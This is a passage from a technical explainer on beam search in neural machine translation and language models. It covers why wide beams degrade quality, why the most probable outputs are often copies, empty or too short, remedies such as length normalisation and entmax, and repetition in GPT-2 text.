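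They noticed the copies by chance. For four English test sentences, they drew many random French translations and plotted the probability of each against its BLEU score. One group of outputs had extremely high probabilities but extremely low BLEU scores. These outputs were almost perfect copies of the English sentence.

Wider beams returned more copies of the source sentence. On English–French, the share of outputs that were copies rose from 2.6% with greedy search to 2.9% with a beam of 5, 3.2% with a beam of 10 and 3.5% with a beam of 20. To test whether copies in the training data cause the fall in quality, Ott and colleagues randomly replaced some translations with copies in a small English–German dataset that had none. When they replaced 1%, a beam of 20 lost 3.3 BLEU points. When they replaced 10%, every search they tested except greedy lost more than half its BLEU score.

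The model's probabilities at each position explain why narrow beams are safer. The first word of a copy has a very low probability, about equal to the rate of copies in the training data. But after about three copied words, the probability that the next word will also be copied is close to 1. Suppose a correct translation has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.75. Its total probability is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.0032. Suppose the copy also has 20 tokens, with probabilities of 0.01 for the first, 0.8 and 0.95 for the next two, and 0.99 for each of the other 17. Its total probability is about 0.0064.

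The copy is therefore twice as probable as the translation. A narrow beam is unlikely to return it, because several ordinary first words will have a probability above 0.01 and push the copy out of the beam at the first step. A wide beam may keep it. From then on, the translation loses a quarter of its probability with every token while the copy loses almost nothing, and by the 18th token the copy is more probable. Length normalisation doesn't help because both outputs are equally long.

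Ott and colleagues tried two remedies:

1. Before training, remove sentence pairs that score badly under a model trained on cleaner data.
2. During the search, discard any finished hypothesis that overlaps with the source sentence by half or more.

Each greatly reduced the fall in quality. Together they gave the best result, 0.5 BLEU points above the original system. With a model trained only on the small clean dataset, BLEU rose as the beam widened. Ott and colleagues concluded only that data errors are at least partly responsible.

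They also pointed out that a model can return a copy without being wrong about the data. Suppose that 1% of the translations in the data are copies and that a sentence has 200 equally good translations, which share the other 99%. Each good translation then has a probability of about 0.5%. A model that matched the data perfectly would give the copy 1%, making it the most probable output. The more good translations a sentence has, the more easily a single bad output can be more probable than any of them.

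Another of their experiments shows that the problem also occurs without beam search. They sampled up to 10,000 translations per sentence and kept the most probable one. As the number of samples grew, the BLEU score of this translation rose and then fell, even though its probability kept rising. On 500 English–French sentences, a beam of 5 scored 41.6 BLEU, the most probable of 200 samples scored 36.9, and a beam of 200 scored 33.5. The problem seems to affect any method that picks the most probable translation from a large enough set of candidates.

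However, beam search outputs had higher BLEU scores than samples that were about equally probable, so a narrow beam does more than find probable text. This is probably because sampling sometimes starts with a very improbable word. If copies make up 1% of the data, 200 samples will contain about two full or partial copies on average, whereas a beam of 5 will rarely keep one.

### Improbable openings followed by predictable text

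Copying may be one case of a more general pattern. In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, Cohen and Beck (2019) found that as the beam widened, the search increasingly returned outputs with a very improbable token near the start, followed by tokens with high probabilities. These outputs tended to score worse than less probable outputs without the pattern. They found this in three tasks, which *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) lists as translation, image captioning and summarisation.

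Cohen and Beck measured how far each choice departs from greedy search. Their discrepancy gap is the log-probability of the most probable next token minus that of the token in the output:

gap at step t = max log p(y | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁) − log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

where the maximum is over all tokens y in the vocabulary. Greedy search has a gap of 0 at every step. In the earlier example with "the cat" and "a cat", choosing "a" (0.4) over "the" (0.5) gives a gap of ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22. Starting a copy with a word at 0.01 when the best word has 0.75 gives a gap of 4.3.

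Most discrepancies occur early in the output, and wider beams produce more of these early discrepancies, as He, Sun and colleagues (2023) note in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors*. This is partly because the search starts from a single empty hypothesis, so a beam of 100 has to keep 100 different first tokens, however improbable most of them are. An early discrepancy also leaves more steps in which very predictable tokens can make up for its low probability.

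To fix this, Cohen and Beck stopped the search from making choices with a large gap. In the examples above, a limit of 1 would allow "a cat" but block the copy. This constraint eliminated the fall in quality, which supports their explanation, but a strict limit also makes a wide beam behave more like a narrow one. With a limit of 0, a beam of any width would do little more than greedy search, and its quality couldn't fall as the beam grew. Preventing the fall in quality therefore doesn't by itself make wide beams worth the extra computation.

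Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, describe a similar trade-off. As in the "a cat" example, finding the mode can mean accepting a less probable token to reach a very probable one later, and a narrow beam keeps few such candidates. They therefore suggested that the beam search curse might be better called a blessing, because narrow beams avoid bad output by failing to find the mode. They also noted that wide beams still do worse even with corrections for length, which they took as a sign of a deeper problem.

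A model can be so confident after a bad start partly because it trains only on correct beginnings, the mismatch that Wiseman and Rush had warned of. According to He and colleagues, training also doesn't teach the model to give the correct next token a higher probability after a correct beginning than after a wrong one. A wrong beginning can therefore have a continuation so probable that the whole output is more probable than the correct one.

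### Most sentences do not get worse

Average scores make wide-beam degradation look more uniform than it is. He and colleagues trained models to translate between English and German and compared beams of 5 and 100 on 3,004 news sentences. With the larger of two model sizes, the wider beam lowered BLEU from 28.9 to 27.4 into German and from 33.8 to 33.2 into English. Two other automatic scores, Meteor and COMET, also fell, so BLEU's brevity penalty doesn't fully explain the decline. With the smaller model, scores into English didn't fall.

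They then counted how many individual sentences got better or worse, and repeated the count on 1,267 sentences from medical documents, a kind of text the models had not been trained for:

| Test | Better with a beam of 100 | Same BLEU | Worse with a beam of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, English–German | 506 | 1,968 | 530 |
| News, German–English | 515 | 1,976 | 513 |
| Medical, English–German | 347 | 434 | 486 |
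| Medical, German–English | 275 | 646 | 346 |

The wider beam did not change the score for about two-thirds of the news sentences. Only about one in six got worse, and about as many got better. From German into English, slightly more sentences improved than declined, yet the overall score still fell, so the losses must have been larger than the gains. He et al. found that BLEU usually fell when the wider beam produced a much more probable translation, but was about as likely to rise as to fall when the new translation was only slightly more probable.

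This fits Cohen and Beck's account, in which a limited number of outputs that are wrong but far more probable than the rest cause the damage. A program that could recognise these sentences could use a narrow beam for them and a wide one elsewhere, as He and colleagues mention. On the medical texts, however, 38% of translations into German and 27% of those into English got worse, and in both directions more got worse than improved. Wide beams may therefore be riskier when the text is unlike the training data.

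The wider beam also found better translations, but choosing the most probable candidate often failed to select them. He and colleagues used the reference translations to pick the best candidate in each beam, which a real system can't do. The best of 100 candidates scored much higher than the best of 5, and the gap grew as the model became more accurate during training. The fall in BLEU between beams of 5 and 100 was not strongly linked to the model's accuracy, so a more accurate model of the same kind won't necessarily prevent it.

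He and colleagues also tested models that had very little left to learn. They turned off the usual safeguards against overfitting, trained until the models predicted about 95% of the tokens in the training data correctly, and had them translate 2,000 sentences from that same data. They compared a beam of 5 with exact search and excluded outputs less than a quarter as long as the source. Exact search still scored lower, by 1.3 BLEU points into German and 1.7 into English. With ordinary models and news sentences, the losses were 3.2 and 2.9 points, so a closer fit to the data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

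One sentence from this test shows how weak the link between probability and correctness can be. The human translation ended with "the economic situation in the countries concerned". Beam search returned the same sentence with "of" instead of "in". The model assigned its own version a log-probability of −2.4 and the human one −6.9, so changing one word made the sentence about 90 times more probable, even though the human version was in the training data.

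### Tasks and languages where the effect differs

Wider beams don't make output worse in tasks where an input has only one or a few correct outputs. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) found that they did not lower the scores of models that write the inflected form of a word letter by letter, for example "went" from "go" and "past tense". *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) compares translation with grammar correction, where most of the sentence usually stays the same. Both tasks used the same type of neural network, but wider beams made the output worse only in translation.

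These results are evidence against the idea that neural text generators, or beam search itself, always make output worse when the beam is widened. They also fit Ott and colleagues' argument that probability is spread across many good translations. If a verb has only one correct past tense, that form can receive nearly all the probability, so an error in the training data would have to be very common to become more probable.

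Most studies of beam width in translation cover only a few languages, mainly ones with plenty of training data. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) translated 997 English sentences into 124 languages with NLLB-200, a 3.3-billion-parameter translation model, using beams of 1, 3, 5 and 7. They scored the translations with chrF++, which counts matching sequences of characters and is fairer than BLEU to languages whose words take many forms. About half of the languages benefited from widening the beam to 7. The best width varied so much that they questioned using one setting for all languages.

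They then added six more source languages and tried to predict the effect of widening the beam from 1 to 7 in 364 language pairs. Their predictors included the amount of web text in the target language, how closely the two languages are related, and features of the target language such as word order. Together, these explained 53% of the variation in how much the output's probability rose, but only 9% for how much its quality rose. Languages with varied word forms, and those that tend to put the main word of a phrase last, gained more in probability but did not reliably gain more in quality.

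Target languages with less web text gained more in probability from the wider beam but less in quality. One would expect this if a model's probabilities are a poorer guide to quality in languages it has learned less well. Because Hirak and colleagues tested no beam wider than 7, their study can't show what would happen in these languages with the much wider beams that reduced quality the most in earlier experiments.

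### Beam search over reasoning steps

Some recent systems apply beam search to whole steps of reasoning instead of single tokens. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested this with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. With a beam width of k, each round of their search works as follows:

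1. For each of the k partial solutions, sample k possible next steps, which gives k² candidates.
2. Score every candidate.
3. Keep the k candidates with the highest scores.

With k = 1, the model samples one step after another without selecting among candidates. Dalal and colleagues compared two ways of scoring candidates. One used the model's own perplexity and selected the text that was most predictable to the model. The other used a process reward model, a separate model trained to estimate whether each step of a solution is correct. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

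| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Trained scorer, width 1 | Trained scorer, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

With perplexity as the score, the wider beam did not really improve one model and made the other two worse by 5.4 and 3.9 points. With the trained scorer, the same search improved all three by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Length probably doesn't explain the difference, because perplexity is averaged over tokens and so doesn't automatically favor short solutions.

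Dalal and colleagues explain the results by overestimation. They assume that each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ. One of the n candidates is correct, and its true quality is higher than that of the others by Δ. The correct candidate gets a single random error, which is zero on average. But there are n − 1 wrong candidates, and the luckiest of them will probably have a large positive error. On average, its score exceeds its true quality by about

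σ × √(2 ln(n − 1))

This bonus grows with the number of candidates. At a width of 4, there are 16 candidates and the bonus is about 2.3σ. (The formula suits large pools and overstates the bonus in small ones.) Once the bonus exceeds Δ, the best-looking wrong candidate has a higher expected score than the correct one. Solving for n gives the largest pool for which the search should still help:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

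The largest useful beam width is the square root of n̂, rounded down. If Δ equals σ, n̂ is about 2.6 and the width is 1, so searching doesn't help. If Δ is 3σ, n̂ is 91 and the width is 9. A modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search. Dalal and colleagues consider this limit conservative, since real questions often have several correct next steps and the beam keeps k candidates, not just the top one.

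The experimental results are consistent with this account but don't test the formula closely. Dalal and colleagues couldn't observe Δ or σ directly, and they tested no width above 4, partly because one run on a single subject at that width took about a week on one graphics processor. Random error also doesn't fully explain the losses. If errors were purely random, a correct candidate would still be more likely to get the top score than any particular wrong one, so choosing the top score should beat choosing at random. Llama and Mistral did worse with selection than without it, which suggests that perplexity also systematically favours some wrong steps, perhaps because they are fluent and familiar. Copied source sentences are a systematic error of this kind.

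Mistral's answers to biology questions support both ideas. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the top two candidates' perplexity scores differed by less than 0.1, so the choice between them was nearly random. In one case, the search rejected a path to the correct answer in favour of a wrong one over a difference of 0.009. But in the 25 cases Dalal and colleagues examined where sampling got the right answer and a beam of 4 got it wrong, the wrong solution consistently had the better perplexity. They advise comparing widths of 1 and 2 on a small set of questions first and, if the wider beam doesn't help, improving the scorer instead of widening the search.

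## Why are the most probable outputs too short or even empty?

Every extra token lowers the probability of an output, so a short output can be more probable than a correct long one, even if the model gives each token of the long one a high probability. In one English–German translation test, the most probable output was empty for more than half of the sentences. Greedy search and narrow beams usually discard such outputs early. Many systems also adjust their scores for length, which mostly corrects the length but doesn't make the highest-scoring output the best one.

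### The arithmetic of length

Suppose the correct translation of a sentence has 20 tokens, including the end symbol, and the model assigns each of them a probability of 0.8. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115. Suppose the model also assigns the end symbol a probability of 0.02 at the first step, 40 times less than the correct token. The empty output then has a probability of 0.02, which makes it more probable than the correct translation.

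Length normalisation relies on the fact that averaging the log-probability over tokens reverses the ranking of the two outputs. The average is −0.22 for the translation (the logarithm of 0.8) and −3.91 for the empty output, whose only token is the end symbol.

The longer the correct output, the smaller the probability of stopping at once has to be. At 0.8 per token, it must stay below 0.00013 for a translation of 40 tokens and below 0.0000015 for one of 60. The same applies at every later position. If a correct output has T tokens, stopping before token t is less probable than finishing only if

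p(end symbol | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁) < p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021), in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, counted how often translation models break this condition. In the systems they tested, cutting a human translation off early would have made it more probable at 34% to 56% of positions. A few of the shortened translations may be acceptable, so the ideal rate is not quite zero, but most stop mid-thought.

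### Finding the mode with exact search

Stahlberg and Byrne found out how often the mode itself is empty. Their exact search is depth-first, which means that it follows one partial output as far as it can before it goes back to try another:

1. Run ordinary beam search and record the log-probability of its output. This is the score to beat.
2. Start from the empty text and try every possible next token, beginning with the end symbol.
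3. If the resulting text scores below the score to beat, abandon it and all its continuations. Otherwise, extend it in the same way.
4. Whenever a complete output beats the score, make its score the new one to beat.
5. When nothing is left to try, the best complete output is the mode.

Step 3 is safe because adding tokens never raises a score. In the earlier example with "the cat" and "a cat", greedy search sets the score to beat at 0.20. The search abandons the empty output (0.10), "the dog" (0.175) and "the bird" (0.125), then reaches "a cat" (0.36), which becomes the new best. Trying the end symbol first often raises the score to beat early, so the search can abandon more branches.

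They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences with a standard Transformer, the type of network behind most current systems, translating into German:

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Greedy and beam search gave usable translations but missed the most probable output for most sentences. Even a beam of 100 missed it for 53.6% of sentences. Exact search always found it, but the resulting translations were useless. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that neural translation in its usual form needs "just the right amount of beam search errors".

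As expected from the arithmetic, empty modes were most common for long source sentences, and almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens had one. The type of network made less difference. A recurrent network had an empty mode for 47.7% of sentences and a convolutional network for 41.2%. A larger, carefully tuned Transformer had one for 25.8%, and it also had the best BLEU score with a beam of 10, at 31.7. Better models therefore seem to have fewer empty modes, but a quarter of sentences is still a lot for an error that no human translator would make.

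Banning empty outputs did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length. The bias therefore favours short outputs in general, not only empty ones.

They also ran exact search with the output length fixed. This is much slower, and they dropped any sentence that took more than a day, which left 48.3% of the test set. On these sentences, beam search with a beam of 10 scored 37.0 BLEU. Exact search restricted to the length of the beam search output also scored 37.0, so at a given length the beam's search errors hardly affected BLEU. When restricted to the length of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9. A real system doesn't have that length in advance, but the result suggests that the model's worst ranking errors are between outputs of different lengths.

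### Training compares tokens, not whole outputs

Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, blamed the way models learn. They had built a system that suggested replies in a chat program, and its suggestions were too short even after training on billions of examples. Their argument compares a correct output with a wrong one that is only one token long:

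local margin = log p(correct first token) − log p(wrong token)

global margin = local margin + log-probability of the rest of the correct output

The correct output is more probable than the empty one only if the global margin is positive, but training acts directly on the local margin. In the 20-token example, the local margin is ln(0.8/0.02), or 3.69. The other 19 tokens contribute −4.24, so the global margin is −0.55 and the empty output is more probable. Training could make up the difference by raising the local margin further, but the first step already contributes little to the training loss, and regularisation, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small, discourages larger margins. Each additional token lowers the global margin, and lowers it more if the input has many good answers, as "How are you?" does, because those answers share the probability.

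They tested the argument on artificial data. In 40% of cases the sequence was a single 0. In the other 60% it began with a 1, and the remaining tokens were all 1s with probability 0.9, whatever the sequence's length. The all-1s sequence therefore had a true probability of 0.54, compared with 0.4 for the single 0, and should always have ranked first. The model learned this ranking without regularisation, but with a modest amount it ranked the single 0 first whenever the longer sequence had more than two tokens.

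Sountsov and Sarawagi found the same pattern in real conversations, using models trained on Reddit comments and film subtitles. In more than 98% of the cases where beam search with a beam of 15 returned the wrong reply, the model gave the correct reply a lower total probability than the wrong one, so a better search would not have helped. In 27% of the Reddit errors and 21% of the subtitle errors, the model gave the correct reply a higher probability at the first token where the two replies differed, but a lower probability overall.

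They proposed a model that scores each reply as a whole and picks the best from a list of 100,000 common messages. For replies longer than eight tokens, the correct reply was never among the standard model's top five, but it was often among the new model's. This kind of model avoids the bias, but it can only choose from a fixed list, so it doesn't help with translation.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, connected the problem to label bias, a weakness already known in models that label the words of a sentence one by one. Suppose a program translates the French "un hélicoptère" word by word, choosing the article before it reads the noun. It gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. After "a", it can choose "helicopter", "chopper" or "whirlybird", and "helicopter" gets 0.6. After "an", the only option is "autogyro", which gets 1. So "a helicopter"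 has a probability of 0.36 and "an autogyro" has 0.4. Reading "hélicoptère" should have made "an" less likely, but the probabilities of everything that can follow a given beginning must add up to one, so later words can't lower the total for that beginning.

The end symbol is an extreme case of this because nothing comes after it, so if a model gives stopping too much probability, no later step can correct the mistake. Murray and Chiang describe the consequence as a budget, in which the score of the empty output limits how much log-probability the full translation can use up. The model has to set that limit before it generates any words.

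One of their examples is the sentence "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing." The model gave the empty translation a log-probability of −10.1, or about 1 in 24,000. The correct translation's cumulative log-probability had already fallen that low by its third token.

### Why narrow beams escape

In the rowing example, the end symbol ranked 622nd among the possible first tokens. Greedy search and any beam much narrower than 622 would discard the empty output at the first step, before the probability of the correct translation had fallen below that of the empty output. A beam of 1,000 would keep the empty output and return it.

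In *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, Yang, Huang and Ma describe two effects they observed in Chinese–English translation. As the beam widened, the first few end symbols appeared earlier, because a wider beam has room for less probable tokens. Shorter finished candidates also had better scores, as they showed with 242 candidates for a single sentence. A wide beam therefore collects more short translations and then chooses the shortest among them. Ott and colleagues had blamed wide-beam degradation on copied source sentences, but Yang, Huang and Ma doubted that this was the main cause, because the copying problem had been found only in data for European languages.

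### How the end symbol gets its probability

Training data for translation normally contains no empty translations, so a model should learn that stopping immediately is very improbable. The margin argument doesn't explain why this fails to happen. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) removed every pair with an empty side from their German–English data, trained a Transformer, and translated 200 sentences with a beam size of 512. More than half of the translations were still empty.

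"Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs" gives two reasons. The first is label smoothing, a common training technique that reduces overconfidence. It lowers the target probability of the correct token from 1 to 1 − ε, typically 0.9, and divides the rest equally among all other tokens. The correct token's log-probability falls only slightly, but the difference adds up over a sentence. In the paper's German–English model, correct tokens had an average log-probability of −0.40 without label smoothing and −0.51 with it. Without label smoothing, a 20-token translation therefore has a log-probability of about −8.0, higher than the empty output's −8.94. With it, the translation's log-probability is about −10.2, lower than the empty output's −9.41.

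The other reason is that every sentence ends with the same symbol. The network calculates a token's score by multiplying its current internal state by a fixed list of numbers for that token. The end symbol's list has to produce a high score at the end of sentences of every length, so it is hard for the same list to produce an extremely low score at the start. No sentence in the training data began with the end symbol, yet in the model with label smoothing, its log-probability as the first token was −9.41, far above the least probable token's −17.67.

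To test this, Shi and colleagues gave each output length its own end symbol, 512 in all, and allowed a translation to finish only with the symbol that matched its length. For German–English, the results were:

| Training | Log-probability of stopping at once | Empty outputs | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One end symbol, no label smoothing | −8.94 | 43.0% | 0.35 |
| One end symbol, label smoothing | −9.41 | 52.5% | 0.26 |
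| Separate end symbols, label smoothing | −30.7 | 2.5% | 0.74 |

Label smoothing increased the number of empty outputs, but most of them remained without it. Using separate end symbols removed nearly all of them. But the translations were still 26% too short, so the shared symbol explains the empty outputs better than the general bias toward short ones. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the new symbols improved translation quality.

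Their account also explains why the share of empty outputs differs between languages. The same method left only 1% to 3% of translations between Chinese and Japanese empty, and translation length was easier to predict from the source there than in the English–German data. When they removed English–German training pairs with unusual lengths, keeping the most common 75% of translation lengths for each source length, the share of empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 20%. It fell to 1% when they kept only the most common 50%. Predictable lengths apparently help a model learn with more certainty where a sentence can't end.

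Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, checked whether the end symbol's probabilities were accurate. Tokens given a probability of about 0.9 should be correct about 90% of the time. In one recurrent English–German model, end symbols with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95 were correct only 60% of the time. Such overestimates would cut sentences short. But the Transformer they tested underestimated the end symbol's probability. Since the most probable output is often empty for Transformers too, overestimation can't be the general explanation. Their remedy lowered the end symbol's probability while the network's attention had covered only a small part of the source, and also adjusted the probabilities of other tokens. It raised BLEU by up to 0.4 points and reduced the losses from wide beams.

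Kulikov and colleagues instead changed the training, adding a term to the loss that penalises every position where stopping is more probable than the rest of the sentence. The share of such positions fell to 3% in their best case and 17% in a harder one. Wide beams then lost much less quality, but they still did worse than narrow ones, which did not improve. So putting too much probability on early stopping causes much of the quality loss with wide beams, but something else must contribute too.

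### Adjusting the score for length

Most practical remedies leave the model alone and change the score that beam search uses to compare outputs. There are three common ones, where |y| is the number of tokens in the output:

- Length normalisation: log p(y | x) / |y|
- Per-word reward: log p(y | x) + γ|y|
- Google's 2016 score: log p(y | x) / lp(y) + cp(x, y)

Google's formula, from *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, has two parts:

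lp(y) = (5 + |y|)^α / (5 + 1)^α

cp(x, y) = β × Σᵢ log(min(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ, 1))

The length penalty lp is a softer version of dividing by the length. With α = 0 it has no effect, and Google's engineers usually set α to 0.2. In the 20-token example, setting α to 0.2 divides the translation's score of −4.46 by 1.33, which gives −3.35. This is higher than the empty output's −3.91, so the translation wins.

The coverage penalty cp lowers the score if the translation ignores parts of the source. The term aᵢⱼ is the share of output token j's attention that goes to source token i, so each output token's shares sum to 1. A source token that receives at least 1 in total across the whole output adds no penalty. An empty output has only the end symbol's attention. If this is spread evenly over 20 source tokens, each gets 0.05, and with β = 0.2 the penalty is 0.2 × 20 × ln 0.05, or about −12, which rules out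 the empty output almost completely.

On English–French, uncorrected scores gave 30.3 BLEU. The length penalty alone raised this to at most 31.2, the coverage penalty alone raised it to 31.4, and using both did no better. Correcting too strongly, with α and β both at 1, lowered BLEU to 27.2. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* likewise reports no further gain from adding a coverage penalty to a large enough length penalty. After Google's engineers had trained the model further on a measure of whole-sentence quality, the corrections added only 0.2 points, presumably because that training already penalises missing text.

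The per-word reward comes from phrase-based translation. Unlike length normalisation, it adds a fixed amount for each token, so it is easy to apply to partial outputs during the search. In the 20-token example, a reward of 0.03 per token is enough to put the translation ahead. A reward above 0.22 would more than cancel the cost of a token with a probability of 0.8, and the search would then gain by adding such tokens indefinitely. Murray and Chiang set γ automatically. They translated about 1,000 sentences, raised γ if the output was too short, lowered it if it was too long, and repeated this until it settled. In Russian–English translation, the two simple corrections compare as follows:

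| Correction | BLEU, beam of 10 | Length ratio | BLEU, beam of 1,000 | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 0.90 | 3.7 | 0.31 |
| Length normalisation | 26.2 | 0.96 | 25.3 | 1.02 |
| Per-word reward | 26.5 | 0.98 | 25.7 | 1.02 |

Without a correction, 37.3% of the translations from the wide beam were empty. Either correction recovered nearly all of the loss, which is strong evidence that length was the main problem. With either one, though, the beam of 1,000 still scored about a point lower than a narrower beam. The reward also has to be tuned separately for each system. With a beam of 10, the best γ was 1.20 for French–English and 0.35 for English–French, although the two models had the same design and training data.

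Outputs can still be too short after length normalisation. In the Chinese–English experiments in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, translations with normalisation and a beam of about 40 were 12% too short on the development set. The stopping rule was partly responsible. A normalised score can rise as a text grows, so a search that stops after a fixed number of finished outputs may miss a longer one with a higher score. Continuing until no unfinished output could still overtake the best finished one added about 0.9 BLEU points, but the translations were still 9% too short.

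Yang, Huang and Ma did better by predicting the right length from the source sentence. One of their methods adds a reward for each word only up to the predicted length, extending an idea from *When to Finish?* by Huang and colleagues. Another, BP-Norm, takes the average log-probability per token and subtracts a penalty if the output is shorter than predicted, similar to BLEU's brevity penalty. With wide beams, both produced translations within 2% of the right length and scored about 40 BLEU on the development set, against 38.2 for plain normalisation. Quality kept rising as they widened the beam to a width of about 40.

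Stahlberg and Byrne tested whether length was all that was wrong by running exact search on normalised scores. Since these can rise, their shortcut no longer works as it stands, and the search has to keep a separate score to beat for each length. On the 48.3% of the test set where it finished, the results were:

| Search | BLEU without normalisation | BLEU with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam of 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
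| Beam of 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 |

Length normalisation corrected the short outputs of exact search, raising its length ratio from 0.74 to 1.03. But the outputs with the highest possible normalised scores were, on average, 0.6 points worse than those a beam of 10 found without normalisation. Although this difference is small and comes from one model and the easier half of one test set, it suggests that some of the narrow beam's advantage is unrelated to length.

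### Giving bad outputs a probability of zero

Softmax gives every token some probability, so every output is possible, including the empty one. Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, replaced it with entmax, a function that can give tokens a probability of exactly zero. In the version they used for translation, a token with score z gets

p = max(0, 1 + (z − τ)/2)²

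where τ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and −2, softmax gives about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, while entmax gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0. If the end symbol has a probability of zero at the first step, no beam can ever return an empty output, however wide it is. Entmax can also give a token a probability of exactly 1, and such tokens add length without any cost.

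Peters and Martins counted how often the empty output was more probable than the output of beam search with a beam of 5. Across six translation directions without label smoothing, this happened for 4% to 23% of sentences with softmax and, in every case, for less than 1% with entmax. Entmax also raised BLEU by 0.6 to 1.1 points. *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021), which used more training data, reports that the empty output was more probable than the beam search output for 31.7% of English–Russian sentences with softmax and for none with entmax.

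Label smoothing partly undid this benefit. At the usual strength of 0.1, softmax models gave the empty output the higher probability for 22% to 54% of sentences. For entmax models, the share ranged from under 1% for German and English to 44% for English–Romanian, and for some language pairs it changed greatly between training runs. These comparisons also involve only the empty output, so a translation that breaks off halfway could still be more probable than a complete one.

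### Large language models

Models that do much more than translate can also have empty modes. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found a way to run exact search on language models with 7 billion parameters, and tested three of them on 1,000 written instructions. LLaMA, which had only learned to continue text, had an empty mode for 70.7% of the instructions. Alpaca and Guanaco, versions of LLaMA trained further on full answers to users' requests, had empty modes for 16% and 7.7%. All three models are the same size, so the extra training must account for the difference.

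The mode was empty more often for instructions with longer expected answers. The probability the models gave to stopping at once stayed about the same or fell for these instructions, but the probability of any single good answer fell faster, because it shrinks with every token and with every alternative wording. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with one short answer. When Yoshida and colleagues excluded outputs that were too short, the modes in translation and story writing were usually fluent.

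Length normalisation can also overcorrect and favour long outputs too much. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, studied language models that recommend products by writing out a title, using a beam search restricted to titles in the shop's catalogue. The systems recommended products with short titles too often when the search scored titles by total log-probability, and products with long titles too often when it used length normalisation.

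This happens because the first few tokens of a long title usually identify the product, which makes the remaining tokens almost certain. Suppose one title has five tokens and a log-probability of −6, and another has 15 tokens and a log-probability of −9, nearly all of it from the first five. The long title is 20 times less probable, but it ranks higher after dividing by the number of tokens, because its average is −0.6 against −1.2. Li and colleagues instead divide by the sum of log₂(number of tokens the catalogue allows) over all steps, so that a token with no alternative adds nothing to the length. Together with a change to how the model processes the customer's past purchases, this improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 17% on average.

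## Why does open-ended text written this way repeat itself?

When greedy or beam search writes a story or an article, the text often repeats one phrase or sentence until it reaches the length limit. The immediate cause is a feedback loop. A language model gives a sentence a higher probability once the text contains it, and each repeat tends to raise that probability again. Greedy search can't leave the loop while the repeat remains the most probable continuation at every position. Researchers have attributed the problem to the training objective, to repetition in the training data, to the structure of language and to copying inside the network. The experimental evidence is strongest for repetition in the training data and for copying, which may be two descriptions of the same process.

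### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known measurements come from Holtzman and colleagues, who used GPT-2 Large, a model that is now small and old. It has 762 million parameters and was trained only to predict the next token of web pages. The researchers gave it the opening of a page, at most 40 tokens long, and let it continue until it wrote the end symbol or the passage reached 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages with each decoding method and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

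| Decoding method | Repetitive passages | Perplexity of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam of 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |

The model gave the tokens of greedy and beam search text an average probability of about 0.67 (a geometric mean, equal to 1 divided by the perplexity), compared with about 0.08 for human text. Greedy and beam search therefore did find text that was probable under the model, even when that text looped. Human writing rarely stayed with highly probable tokens for long, which Holtzman and colleagues attributed to people's reluctance to state the obvious.

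In one example, the prompt described unicorns living in the Andes, and beam search with a width of 32 repeated the name of a Mexican university. Wider beams produced fewer repetitive passages, largely because the average passage became steadily shorter as the beam widened. The number of different three-token sequences stayed constant and very low. With the unicorn prompt and a beam width of 64 or more, the model stopped without writing anything.

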